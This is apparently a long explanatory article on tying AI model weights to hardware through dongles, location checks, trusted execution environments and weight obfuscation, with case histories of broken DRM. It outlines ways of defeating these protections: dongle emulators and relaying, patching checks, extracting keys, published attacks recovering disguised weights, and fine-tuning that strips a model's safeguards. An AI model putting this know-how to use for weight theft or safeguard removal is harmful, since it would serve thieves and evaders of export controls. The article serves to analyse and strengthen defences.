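# Tying AI Software to Hardware: Dongles, Location Checks and Their Limits

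## What does it mean to tie AI software to a piece of hardware?

Tying software to hardware means distributing a program so that it works only when a particular physical object is present. The object can be a small device that plugs into the computer, a processor of an approved type, or a unit that reports its location. Publishers of ordinary software adopted such ties to stop customers from sharing paid programs. In the 2020s, researchers and policy analysts took up the idea for AI, where the purposes also include enforcing export controls and keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading.

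The most familiar form is the dongle. *What is a "node-locked" activation?*, a Rockwell Automation help page for industrial software, describes the dongle as a security device that the program needs in order to run. A customer can copy the licence file onto ten computers, but the program will start only on the one with the dongle attached.

### Weights

AI software consists of program code and weights. The code loads the model, converts a user's text into numbers, carries out the arithmetic and turns the result back into text. The weights are numbers used in that arithmetic. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts billions of them until the model's output fits the training data, and what the model can do depends on their final values. The weights are stored in a file, which anyone with access can copy like any other file.

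Producing that file is expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of 78 million dollars for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids these costs and needs only two more things to run the model. One is computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). The other is the architecture, the plan by which the numbers fit together, which a thief may be able to infer from the structure of the weights. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

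A provider can close the account of a customer who misuses a hosted model, but it cannot recall a file containing the model's weights. Someone with the file can also change the weights, which produce many of the model's safeguards, such as its refusals of dangerous requests. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a small amount of further training removed such safeguards and left the model's abilities intact.

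### Keys, signatures and challenges

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can turn it back into plaintext, the usable form. A typical modern key is 32 bytes long, which allows far too many possible keys for anyone to try them all. A provider can therefore send an encrypted weights file over the open internet and concentrate on guarding the key.

That works while the file is in storage or in transit. Protecting the weights during use is harder, because an ordinary processor needs them in plaintext to run the model. Gekker and colleagues therefore treat protection during use as a separate layer that depends on special hardware.

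A digital signature uses two related keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and signs with it, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. In a challenge-response exchange, one side sends a fresh random number and the other signs it, which shows that the signer has the private key without revealing the key.

As a toy example, suppose a dongle holds the private number 7, and the program holds the public numbers 3 and 33. The program sends the challenge 4. The dongle raises 4 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 16. The program then raises 16 to the third power, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the number it sent. The next challenge will be different, so a recording of the old reply is useless. Numbers this small offer no security, because anyone can split 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the 7 from those factors. Real systems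 of this type use numbers hundreds of digits long, which nobody knows how to split in a reasonable time.

Aura and Gollmann (1999), in *Software License Management with Smart Cards*, built a licensing scheme on this exchange. Each card has its own pair of keys, and the private one never leaves the card. The publisher signs a certificate that licenses a given program to the card with a given public key. When the program starts, it checks the publisher's signature and then challenges the card. A successful reply proves that a device with the right key is answering, but not who plugged it in, where it is, or what else the computer is doing. Some processors can also sign a statement about their own identity and the software they are running, a technique called attestation.

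### The customer as adversary

Ordinary encryption protects a sender and a recipient, who are on the same side, from an eavesdropper. With controlled AI software, the recipient may be the adversary. They must be able to use the weights but not keep them, even though they own the machine, can open its case and can take as long as they like.

*LoREnc* (2026), a proposal for protecting models on users' own devices, assumes that an owner can easily inspect the device's memory and analyse the stored weights. It therefore claims only practical resistance to certain methods of recovering the weights, and it does not cover physical attacks or direct leaks of the key.

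Aura and Gollmann had described a solution in principle a quarter of a century earlier. The publisher delivers encrypted code, and a tamper-resistant processor both decrypts and runs it, so the owner can never reach the plaintext. Aura and Gollmann considered this the only theoretically secure arrangement and anything less to some extent security by obscurity, but they saw no way to make customers buy such processors. Two modern ideas take a similar approach. Processors are already on sale with trusted execution environments, which are built to keep code and data hidden from the machine's operator. Gekker and colleagues also propose a "secure weight module", a sealed device that would store the weights and do all the computing inside its casing. This would put a full AI processor in a tamper-resistant box, and they expect it to take several more years to reach production.

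A provider could avoid this difficulty by keeping the model on its own servers, but the customer would then have to send private data to the provider and depend on the service being available, as Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*. Giving the customer the weights removes these drawbacks, but the provider loses control of the model. Several research groups have tried to avoid both problems with software alone, by releasing the weights in a disguised form that still runs. Yang and colleagues found that the security claims for such schemes rested on informal argument, and they recovered the original weights from the version released under one prominent scheme, TaylorMLP.

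### Four aims

A hardware tie can serve four different aims, and success at one of them implies little about the rest.

Proving who the user is requires a secret or an object that only that user has. A dongle is weak evidence of identity because it gives the same reply no matter who is using it.

In the case of a dongle, "copy protection" means only that a copy of the software is useless without the right hardware. The publisher cannot prevent the copying itself once the customer has the file.

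Reverse engineering means using the shipped product to recover something the publisher meant to hide, such as the code's logic, the key or the weights. Yang and colleagues give an exact test for whether a scheme protects the weights. An attacker receives the released version, along with any public key, and tries to produce weights that match the originals to within a small tolerance. The scheme passes if no efficient attacker has more than a negligible chance of success. They consider this test too weak in practice, because an attacker may obtain a version that runs just as well without recovering the original weights.

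Location checks can be used to find out where software is or to restrict where it runs. A device that reports its position to a server reveals a move but does not stop it. Restricting use requires the device to stop working, or work less well, in the wrong place. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would enter a restricted mode if they could not confirm an allowed location by exchanging signals with a trusted "landmark". It also warns that whoever runs the landmarks decides which places are allowed, and could disable a particular chip by not answering its signals.

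A laboratory could pass every identity and location check by keeping its dongle in the approved room and lending it to nobody, yet a staff member could still copy the unencrypted weights from the computer's memory.

### Who has proposed such ties

Licensing is the oldest motive for tying software to hardware. *Location Driven Software Licensing* (Vedantam, 2017), a patent application filed by the software company Flexera in 2015, comes close to combining a dongle with a location check. A wireless token, which may be a key-chain dongle, sends an identification number to the computer, which forwards it to a server at intervals. A sensor determines where the computer is. The program runs only while the server confirms the number and the computer stays inside a licensed region. A user who leaves the region receives an offer to buy a licence for the new one.

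The commercial argument is much the same for AI models. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) suggests that the industry would probably tie models to hardware if easy copying ruined the business of selling them. It ranks three methods from loosest to tightest: encrypting the model so that only a verified processor can decrypt it, linking it to the tiny physical irregularities that make each chip unique, and building its weights permanently into the silicon. *Integrated Architecture for Neural Networks and Security Primitives using RRAM Crossbar* (2023) develops a version of the second method, in which the chip generates the decryption key from its own irregularities each time the model runs.

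Export control is a second reason to tie AI software to hardware. CSIS's *Digitizing Export Controls* notes that critical technology increasingly leaves a country as data, which border officers cannot inspect. Most of the detailed proposals still concern chips. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) proposes disabling AI chips that have no unused licence from a regulator. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes such licences as temporary passwords, each valid for a set amount of computation, so a stolen or smuggled chip would soon lose most of its value.

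The third motive is non-proliferation. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without a certified system for regulating advanced AI could not import the most advanced chips, and one phase of the plan would add security features to the chips.

Satellite positioning gets little attention in this literature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists it as an option for chips, but warns that false signals can easily fool it and that each chip would need an antenna. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* adds that the signals often don't get through data centre walls. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* favours timing signals between the chip and known servers, which is less precise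 but harder to fool.

A web search and a search of research preprints found no worked-out design for a satellite dongle that protects AI software. Neither was a systematic patent search, so such a design may exist. Flexera's patent application is the closest match, but it concerns software in general and does not put the location sensor in the token.

### The example system

In place of the missing design, we can use a hypothetical product, a language model with 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each. The weights make a file of 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive and takes about 19 minutes to transmit at one gigabit per second. The file is small compared with those of the largest models, whose weights RAND estimates in terabytes.

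The provider encrypts the model's weights and ships them with a dongle that contains the key and a satellite receiver. When the customer starts the program, the dongle works out its position. If the position is within an approved area, the dongle releases the key, and the computer decrypts the weights into its memory and runs the model. The check repeats at intervals, and if one fails, the program is supposed to stop and erase the decrypted weights.

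For this to keep the model under control, all of the following must hold:

1. Nobody can extract the key from the dongle.
2. Nobody can alter the program so that it saves the key or keeps running after a failed check.
3. The customer cannot read the plaintext weights from the computer's memory.
4. The satellite signals are genuine, and the receiver can pick them up where the computer stands.
5. The dongle is beside the computer that runs the model, and nobody is relaying its messages to a machine elsewhere.
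6. The people who manage the keys and the list of approved places are honest and keep both secure.
7. No less protected copy of the weights exists, whether on the provider's servers or with another customer.
8. The customer cannot use the model's answers to train a close imitation, a process known as distillation.

The first two are close to the assumptions Aura and Gollmann made for their smart cards. They described both as difficult problems and left them for others to solve.

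How hard these conditions are to meet depends on the adversary. RAND sorts attackers into five levels of "operational capacity". *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) uses the same levels unchanged. Three adversaries cover most of that range. The figures are upper limits for a single operation, and the state's figures span RAND's two highest levels.

| Adversary | People | Time | Budget |
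|---|---|---|---|
| Careless customer | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| Criminal group | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| State with a laboratory | 100 to 1,000 specialists | A year to several years | $10 million to $1 billion |

A careless customer, who hardly counts as an attacker, might copy the file to a second computer, lend out the dongle or take a laptop abroad. The example system would stop most of this even if several of the eight assumptions were unreliable. A criminal group will look for whichever assumption is easiest to break. A state can also take several dongles apart, even if that ruins most of them.

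RAND designed its scale for attacks on an AI company's premises, and at the lower levels it assumes that outside attackers start with no access. A buyer of the example system starts with the encrypted weights, the dongle and the computer on his desk. He resembles the disgruntled employees whom RAND places on the same level as criminal groups because their access makes up for their lack of resources. The levels are also less separate than the table suggests, because if a criminal group extracts the plaintext weights once and publishes them, the careless customer can download a copy that needs no dongle.

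## How does a dongle protect software, and how does the protection fail?

A dongle protects a program by holding something the program needs. That may be a fixed number, a secret key for answering challenges, or a piece of the program itself. Each of these stops some attacks but not others.

### A fixed number

In the simplest design, the program reads a serial number from the dongle at startup and stops if the number isn't the expected one.

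The reply never changes, so anyone who records it once can write an emulator, a small program that imitates the dongle by sending the same number. The protected program can't distinguish the two. After one person writes the emulator, customers with no technical skill can download it. A fixed number keeps careless customers within their licence, but it offers almost no protection against someone trying to break it.

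### Challenges and answers

If the program sends a new random challenge each time, an emulator needs either the dongle's secret key or an answer to every challenge the program might send.

If a dongle's challenges are short, it is easy to collect all the answers. A 16-bit challenge has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible values. If the dongle takes 10 milliseconds to answer each one, someone who borrows it can record every answer in about 11 minutes. At 16 bytes per answer, the table takes up one megabyte. An emulator that looks up its replies in this table works as well as the real dongle, even though its author never learned the key.

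Each extra bit in the challenge doubles the time needed to go through every possible value. A 32-bit challenge would take the borrower 497 days. A 128-bit challenge has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ values and would take about 10²⁹ years at the same speed.

Long challenges help only if they are unpredictable. The customer's own computer generates them, so a customer who can make it repeat an old challenge can send back the old answer. Some dongles use the same secret key to calculate answers and to check them. A publisher who doesn't want to put this key in the program may instead include a short list of challenges with their correct answers, so an attacker needs to record only those answers. The smart cards of Aura and Gollmann avoid this weakness because the program checks their signatures with a public key, which doesn't need to be hidden.

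An attacker can also try to extract the dongle's secret key. Known methods include opening the chip and probing its circuits, measuring the power it uses while it calculates, and disturbing its power supply until it makes an error that reveals information about the key. Anyone with the key can make unlimited working copies of the dongle. Aura and Gollmann tried to limit the damage by giving every card its own key, so that a publisher's server could detect repeated requests for the same update made with the same key. They also let licences move only from older cards to newer ones, so that pirates could not use a cracked old card to copy new products.

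Those measures suit software that people keep updating. The provider of the example system could also give each customer a different key, which might help trace a leak. But every customer's file decrypts to the same weights, so one extracted key is enough to expose them.

People who never paid for the software can share a dongle without extracting its key. Aura and Gollmann describe pirates who alter the card reader's software so that it forwards challenges from many computers over a network to one card, which serves as the dongle, and returns the answers. If each computer checks every five minutes and each answer takes 10 milliseconds, one dongle can serve 30,000 computers. The publisher can limit how often the dongle answers, but the dongle then needs a built-in timer or counter. The program can also require direct access to the reader, but the computer's owner may be able to alter the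 operating system that connects them. In the example system, forwarding also defeats the location check, because the dongle can stay in the approved room while the model runs in another country.

### Cutting out the check

The cryptography protects the software only if the program sends the challenge and acts on the reply. After the exchange, the program either continues or stops, and in compiled code that decision can depend on a single instruction. Someone who changes that instruction so that the program always continues has removed the protection, whether the challenge is 16 bits long or 128.

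Aura and Gollmann thought altering the software would probably be easier than extracting a key from a card. They mainly suggested making altered copies unattractive. The publisher signs the code, and the operating system warns the user if the signature no longer matches. A business that fears malicious software might heed the warning, but it would have no effect on an attacker who altered the code himself.

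Publishers also try to hide the decision by scattering checks through the program, disguising them as ordinary calculations and adding code to detect alterations. In 1999, Aura and Gollmann expected such obfuscation to delay reverse engineers significantly, but not to stop them. At that time, a skilled person had to read the compiled code. Language models can now do some of that reading, by turning machine instructions into something close to source code and suggesting what an unlabelled function does. Tests of this ability mostly use short functions and measure whether the reconstructed code compiles and gives the right results. Finding thirty disguised checks in a large commercial program is a different task, so it is hard to say how much of the old delay remains, and publishers would be unwise to count on all of it.

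The delay hardly matters for the example system, because an attacker who has the plaintext weights and knows the architecture can run the model with a different program that has no check. The code that runs a language model is very similar across models, and free versions are public.

The provider can make the check impossible to skip by encrypting the software and keeping the key in the dongle, as the example system does. A customer who deletes the check still cannot read the weights. Aura and Gollmann considered this arrangement effective for testing whether a token is present, but still only a way of obscuring the check, because someone with special tools can read the decrypted program from the computer's memory and save it. The dongle in the example system also sends the computer the same key every time, so this last step is no stronger than a fixed serial number. A customer who records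 the key once, or copies the memory once after a lawful start, can run the model permanently without the dongle, and the repeated location checks can no longer prevent it.

### Running part of the program on the dongle

A publisher can avoid handing over a key by moving some of the program into the dongle. For example, an engineering program might send the dimensions of a bridge to the dongle, which calculates the stresses and returns them. The code for this calculation never enters the computer's memory, and if someone removes the call to the dongle, the program can't calculate stresses.

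An attacker can still share the dongle over a network or extract the code from its chip. They can also record the hidden code's inputs and outputs and write a replacement that matches them. If the code converts miles to kilometres, one or two examples are enough to work it out, but a long calculation that depends on many hidden values may be impossible to reconstruct. The publisher therefore needs a function that is essential to the software, hard to guess and small enough for a cheap chip to run quickly.

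The weights are the part of a language model most worth hiding, but they are far too large to send from a dongle every time the model needs them. Suppose the dongle in the example system stored all 140 gigabytes and sent them to the computer over a link of 10 gigabits per second. Sending all 1,120 gigabits once would take 112 seconds. An ordinary language model uses all its weights to produce each token, and when it serves one user, it has to read them again for every token. A reply of 100 tokens, or about 75 words, would take just over three hours. If the model served many users at once, they could share each reading, but each user would still wait 112 seconds per token. The memory beside an AI processor delivers data more than a thousand times faster than this link.

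Sending the weights over the slow link would not keep them secret either, because they would reach the computer as plaintext and the customer could save a full copy in under two minutes. To keep the weights inside, the dongle would have to do the arithmetic too. A small dongle can't do that, so it can only hold the keys to a model. A device that did the arithmetic would be an AI processor in a sealed case, like the "secure weight module" that Gekker and colleagues propose.

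### Splitting a model between protected and open hardware

A small protected processor might still guard a large language model by doing a little of the work in each of the model's layers. Each layer multiplies the data by large matrices of weights and then performs some lighter steps, such as rescaling the results. The data is much smaller than the weights. In a 70-billion-parameter model of Meta's Llama 3 family, each layer passes on a list of 8,192 numbers per token, or about 16 kilobytes. Sending this list to a dongle and back at each of the model's 80 layers transfers 2.6 megabytes per token, which the same link carries in about 2 milliseconds.

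The heavy multiplication would have to stay on the customer's machine. Researchers have studied this split with trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are usually better equipped than a dongle but have similar limits. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the protected memory as 16 to 64 megabytes for Arm's TrustZone and about 128 megabytes for the first version of Intel's SGX. A single matrix from one layer of the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 896 megabytes in the format the paper's calculation needs. Newer server processors can protect many gigabytes, but they still do the arithmetic far more slowly than a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models.

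#### Choosing which parts to hide

The early proposals hid the parts of a model that seemed most revealing and left the rest exposed. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) sorted them into five types. Some hid the last layers, some the first layers, some randomly chosen middle layers and some only the largest weights. The fifth type hid the steps that need less computation and disguised the weights used in the rest.

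Zhang and colleagues attacked one system of each type. Their hypothetical thief downloads a public model with a suitable architecture and replaces its weights with whatever the protected model leaves exposed. The thief then trains this hybrid on the protected model's answers to a set of questions less than 1% the size of the original training data. For comparison, they also attacked a "black box" model, which runs entirely inside the TEE and returns only answers.

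On average, the copies stolen from the five systems were 3.76 to 4.28 times as accurate as the copy of the black box. Copies stolen from unprotected models were also 4.28 times as accurate. In one test on small photographs, the thief's copy classified 95.91% correctly when the model had no protection, 93.94% when the TEE held the first four layers, and 19.88% when the TEE held the whole model.

Hiding more of the model helped, but the share that had to be hidden varied. When the TEE protected the last layers of one network, it had to do 100% of the calculation to match the black box's security on two sets of images, but only 39.44% on two others. Zhang and colleagues found no way to predict the figure without running the experiment. They attribute the problem to owners training the whole model on private data before choosing what to hide. By then, every part of the model contains some of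 the private information.

The paper's own design, TEESlice, reverses that order. The owner starts with a public model, adds small new pieces, trains only those pieces on private data and keeps all of them in the TEE. Against this design, the thief's copies were 1.23 times as accurate as copies made from the black box. The experiments used small image classifiers. The design suits an owner whose secrets are all in the added pieces, but the provider of the example system wants to protect all 70 billion weights.

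More recent systems still hide only selected parts of a model. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shields only the most sensitive of the extra weights that private training adds. *TensorShield* (2025) hides the parts it identifies as critical, and reports a full defence while producing answers 5.85 times faster on average than the leading earlier schemes.

#### Disguising the weights

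Many of the schemes for language models disguise the weights instead. The TEE gives the GPU an altered matrix, the GPU multiplies the data by it, and the TEE corrects the result. The correction must take far less computation than the multiplication, or the TEE might as well do the multiplication itself. Designers have therefore relied on simple alterations, such as shuffling the columns of the matrix or multiplying each column by a secret number.

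Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Game of Arrows* why such disguises fail. Each column of numbers is like an arrow with a length and a direction. Suppose a column is (3, 4) and the secret multiplier is 2. The GPU receives (6, 8), a longer arrow that points the same way. Companies often build a private model by training a public one further, which hardly changes the directions, so the public model might contain (3.1, 3.9) in the same place. A thief who compares directions finds an almost perfect match and knows where the column belongs. Wang and colleagues recovered the private weights from five such schemes with over 98% accuracy. The stolen copies performed 1.67 times as well as copies of a black box, compared with 1.70 times for a model with no protection.

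They then proposed a better disguise, ArrowCloak, which turns every arrow by adding some amount of one secret arrow to it. They argued that undoing this would require solving "learning with errors", a problem cryptographers believe is hard.

A year later, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues rejected this argument and broke the scheme in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026). A valid proof would have to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve learning with errors. Wang and colleagues had only rewritten ArrowCloak in notation similar to that of learning with errors, which doesn't show that it is hard to break. In practice, the scheme was weak because all the columns shared the same secret arrow. A standard mathematical technique can find and remove this shared direction, and then the old comparison works again. Using only the exposed weights and the public model, Liu and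 colleagues matched between 99.92% and 100% of the columns. Their reconstructed classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs.

Using more secret arrows helps somewhat. When Liu and colleagues raised the number from 64 to 512, agreement with the original model fell from 95.53% to 48.05%, although they could still match 99.98% of the columns. Each additional arrow also increases how much the TEE must store and correct.

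Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that the weakness was more general. They wrote the disguises from seven published schemes as special cases of one formula:

(W + S + L) × D × Π

Here W is the original matrix. S changes a small fraction of its entries, L adds a matrix built from a few secret vectors, D rescales the columns and Π shuffles them. All four alterations take little computation to undo, and even together they leave the directions of the columns largely recoverable. Some systems change the alterations every few rounds for safety, but a thief can then compare four versions of the same matrix and work out L.

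| Scheme | Disguise | Published | Successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowNet | Stretches, shuffles and masks | 2023 | Zhang and colleagues, 2023 |
| TransLinkGuard | Shuffles | 2024 | Saini and colleagues, 2026 |
| TSQP | Stretches | 2025 | Zhou and colleagues, 2026 |
| ArrowCloak | Stretches, adds one secret arrow, shuffles | 2025 | Liu and colleagues, 2026 |
| LoRO | Adds a few secret arrows | 2025 | Zhou and colleagues, 2026 |

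Zhou and colleagues also propose a stronger disguise that mixes rows and columns. It reduced their attack to about the black-box level on average. They tested it only against their existing attack, without adapting that attack to the new disguise, and they don't claim the disguise is secure in general.

#### When there is no public model to compare

These matching attacks all rely on a public model. If the provider of the example system trained its model from scratch and never released it, the thief would have no reference arrows. But some schemes would still be vulnerable, because Saini and colleagues found an attack that needs no public model.

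A system based on TransLinkGuard shuffles the model's weights, so the TEE has to shuffle the data to match without letting the customer see how. The TEE hides the data by adding random noise, then subtracts the noise's effect after the GPU has done the multiplication. Calculating the effect of fresh noise requires a large multiplication inside the TEE, which is the work the designers wanted to avoid. With fresh noise, the first token from an 8-billion-parameter model took 187 seconds. The designers instead prepare a few noise patterns and their effects in advance and mix them in random proportions, which cut the wait to 3.61 seconds.

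Mixtures of a few patterns are much less random than they look. If the only pattern were (1, 2), all the noise would be multiples of it, such as (3, 6) or (5, 10). Doubling the first number and subtracting the second would always cancel the noise and leave information about the hidden data. The same method works with ten patterns spread over thousands of numbers. Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer in about 6 minutes, and their attack also worked at the scale of a 405-billion-parameter model. They ran it on a simulation of the protocol and assumed that the TEE was perfect, so better hardware would not have stopped it.

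*SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues) describes the same dilemma across the field, where schemes with security guarantees are slow and efficient ones are insecure. Providers have a strong incentive to choose speed. *LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025) reports a delay of 1.49 times with its disguise, against 112 times with the whole model in the TEE. A provider can avoid this choice by using AI processors that have their own protected mode, but the customer must then own one.

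### How long earlier hardware locks lasted

Consumer electronics makers have locked content to hardware for decades, and their customers have had ample opportunity to attack the locks at home.

DVD players went on sale in Japan in late 1996. Film companies encrypted the discs, and every licensed maker of players received secret keys. In October 1999, programmers published DeCSS, a program that decrypted the films, after getting a key from a software player in which it was poorly hidden. Researchers could soon calculate more of the players' keys, because the encryption used keys of only 40 bits and had other weaknesses. Nobody could re-encrypt the discs already sold.

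Pay-television companies had more ways to respond when their protection was broken. Their smart cards held the keys to encrypted broadcasts, and within a few years of the first services, pirates were selling altered cards. The companies changed their signals and, when that stopped working, sent subscribers new cards. On 21 January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl, the American broadcaster DirecTV transmitted a signal that permanently disabled many pirate cards. Pirates broke one generation of cards after another, but each pirate card was useful only as long as it could decrypt new broadcasts.

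Sony released the PlayStation 3 in November 2006. The console ran only software that carried Sony's digital signature. In December 2010, a group known as fail0verflow showed how to calculate Sony's private signing key from its published signatures. Put simply, each signature s satisfies the equation

s × k = z + r × d

where z comes from the signed software, r comes from k, d is the private key and k is a secret number that must be different every time. Sony had used the same k repeatedly. Two signatures therefore gave two equations with only two unknowns, k and d, and anyone could solve them. The lock had held for four years. The group argued that it had lasted so long partly because Sony had allowed owners to run the Linux operating system on the console, which gave skilled hobbyists little reason to attack it. Sony had withdrawn that option in April 2010.

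Microsoft's Xbox One, released in November 2013, did much better and took over 12 years to hack properly (Pure Xbox, 2026). The researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented the attack, known as Bliss, at the RE//verse conference in 2026. He briefly collapsed the processor's supply voltage at two precise moments during startup (Schneier on Security, *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, 2026). The first collapse made the processor skip the step that sets up memory protection, and the second made it jump to data he controlled.

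Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* estimates that finding the right moments took between 100,000 and several million restarts. At one restart a second, a million would take less than 12 days. The attack targets start-up code that is physically part of the chip, so Microsoft cannot fix the flaw with an update. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* notes that the method works only on the original model and is impractical for widespread use.

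Microsoft had advantages that the provider of the example system lacks. It controlled the processor's security design, the operating system and the sale of games, whereas the example system runs on a computer that the customer chose and can alter. Microsoft could also fix software flaws through updates and shut suspicious consoles out of its online services. Hobbyists had less reason to break the protection because they had an official way to run their own programs, and many of the games were available for ordinary computers. Weights that cost tens of millions of dollars to train would attract much better-funded attackers than the console did.

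Bliss is impractical, but that would not reassure an AI provider much. A games pirate needs a method that works on thousands of customers' consoles, but a thief who wants a model's weights only has to succeed once, on one machine, even if the attempt takes months and ruins a dozen dongles. The stolen weights will then run on any suitable computer. The provider can't respond as a television company can, because the weights keep working without any further signal from it.

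A temporary lock may still be worth having. A four-year-old language model has little commercial value, so a lock that held as long as the PlayStation 3's would protect most of what the provider hoped to earn. This argument doesn't apply to a model that the provider or a government restricts because it could help someone build a weapon. Its abilities will be just as dangerous in four years, even if newer models are better.

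### Lost and broken dongles

Dongles and smart cards inconvenience honest customers whether or not anyone attacks the protection. Aura and Gollmann reported that they were unpopular, mainly because one product's protection often interfered with another's. Users with a single card reader could also have to keep swapping cards. Aura and Gollmann solved this by letting customers move all their licences to one card, but this made losing that card more serious.

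Small devices such as dongles and cards are also easy to steal or damage. Aura and Gollmann suggested a password to make stolen cards useless, and putting the reader inside the computer's case or under lock and key to prevent vandalism. They recommended that publishers replace failed cards generously and record who had received a new one. They expected few customers to lie to get one extra copy.

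That policy makes sense for office software, where a false claim costs the publisher one sale. With the example system, a customer who reports a lost dongle may have sold it to a buyer in a prohibited country. The dongle checks its position without contacting the provider, so the provider can't cancel it remotely. If the provider investigates before sending a replacement, an honest customer has 140 gigabytes of unreadable data until it arrives. A hospital that relied on the model would want a spare dongle, but an attacker could steal the spare or take it apart.

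## Can any method stop the owner of a machine from reading the software it runs?

The dongle in the example system sends its key to a computer that the customer controls, so the customer can save the decrypted weights from memory. A better dongle would not fix this, because the weakness follows from a general argument about software. The argument has four premises, and researchers have tried to avoid each one in a different way.

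| Premise | Approach that tries to avoid it |
|---|---|
| Anyone who can read digital data can copy it. | Quantum copy-protection stores the program in a physical state that nobody can duplicate. |
| Software must be in plaintext while a computer runs it. | Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted weights. |
| The owner of a computer can read everything in it. | Tamper-resistant hardware closes part of the computer to its owner. |
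| Someone who can read a working program can learn its secrets. | Obfuscation scrambles the program so that it still runs but reveals nothing except its answers. |

If the first three premises hold, the owner can make a working copy of any software they can run. If the fourth holds too, they can also extract whatever the publisher hid inside it.

Aaronson's *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money* (2011) blames the difficulties of software and music sellers on how easy it is to copy readable information. Freedom to Tinker's *More on Unbreakable DRM* argues that publishers can't build unbreakable copy protection even if they're willing to treat their customers as enemies. Schneier agrees in *The Fallacy of Trusted Client Software* that technology won't stop professional pirates, but he thinks almost any measure will stop an amateur, provided nobody can break it completely or trivially.

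### Why perfect obfuscation is impossible

Obfuscation lets the customer keep a working copy of the software but is meant to hide the secrets inside it. Companies have sometimes invited hackers to test their protections. In September 2000, for example, the Secure Digital Music Initiative, an industry group, offered $10,000 to anyone who could strip out its copy protection. Schneier (2001), in *Gimmicks Won't Protect Your Digital Assets from Being Copied*, warned companies not to give such contests much credence. A failed attack shows only that the people who tried did not succeed, so cryptographers look for proofs of security.

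A proof needs an exact definition. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, defined an obfuscator as a procedure that rewrites a program under three conditions:

1. The new program gives the same answers as the old one.
2. Its size and running time grow by no more than a fixed power of the original.
3. Anything that someone can efficiently work out from the new program, they could also work out by sending inputs to a sealed box containing the program and reading its answers.

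They then proved that no obfuscator can meet these conditions for every program. The proof uses two programs, C and D, which contain the same two secret numbers, α and β:

C(x) = β if x = α, and 0 otherwise

D(P) = 1 if the program P returns β when given α, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the secrets α and β are 58 and 91. The program C returns 91 for the input 58, and 0 for any other number. D takes another program as input, runs it on 58, and returns 1 if the result is 91. Anyone could find a secret as short as 58 by trying every number, but if α is 128 bits long, that would take about 10²² years at a billion tries a second.

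Suppose someone wants to know whether C is the real program or a fake that always returns 0. If they have C and D only in sealed boxes, they will almost certainly never find the one input at which C and the fake differ. D doesn't help, because it accepts only the text of a program, and they would need to know α and β to write one that makes D return 1.

If they have the code, they can give C to D. Even a scrambled C must return β when given α, so D returns 1. If they give D the impostor instead, it returns 0.

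Code gives its owner this advantage because it is a short description of what the program does with every input, including inputs the owner has never tried. The owner can pass that description to another program without understanding it. The user of a sealed box has only its past answers, which almost certainly don't include the important one.

To extend the proof to a single program, Barak and colleagues joined C and D and added an input that selects which of them runs. The owner can separate the two and feed C to D, unless the obfuscator has made C too long for D to accept. *Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits* (2020), which extends the result to quantum obfuscators, explains how the original proof handles that case. The program also gives out α in encrypted form, performs single steps of a calculation on encrypted values, and checks whether a result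 decrypts to β. The owner can therefore run C on the encrypted α one step at a time, however long C is.

### What the proof leaves open

The theorem rules out an obfuscator that works for every program, but it doesn't show that a language model can't be obfuscated. Researchers have found secure methods for some narrow classes of programs, such as those that recognise a single password.

A complete table of a program's answers is also a perfect obfuscation of the program, because it contains only those answers. Such a table is rarely small enough to build. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so a table of its replies to every two-token prompt would need about 16 billion entries. A table for ten-token prompts would need about 10⁵¹.

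Barak and colleagues also defined a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and always give the same answers, nobody should be able to tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. For example, 2 × (x + 3) and 2x + 6 always give the same result, so a reader of the obfuscated program should be unable to tell which formula the programmer wrote.

This guarantee is hard to apply to a model because it hides the provider's weights only if another program of the same size could give the same answers without revealing them. It isn't clear that such a program exists. In *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator*, Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014) found that if indistinguishability obfuscation, the weaker goal, exists for all programs, then perfect obfuscation fails for many ordinary ones when the attacker has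 certain additional information. These include all encryption algorithms of a common type.

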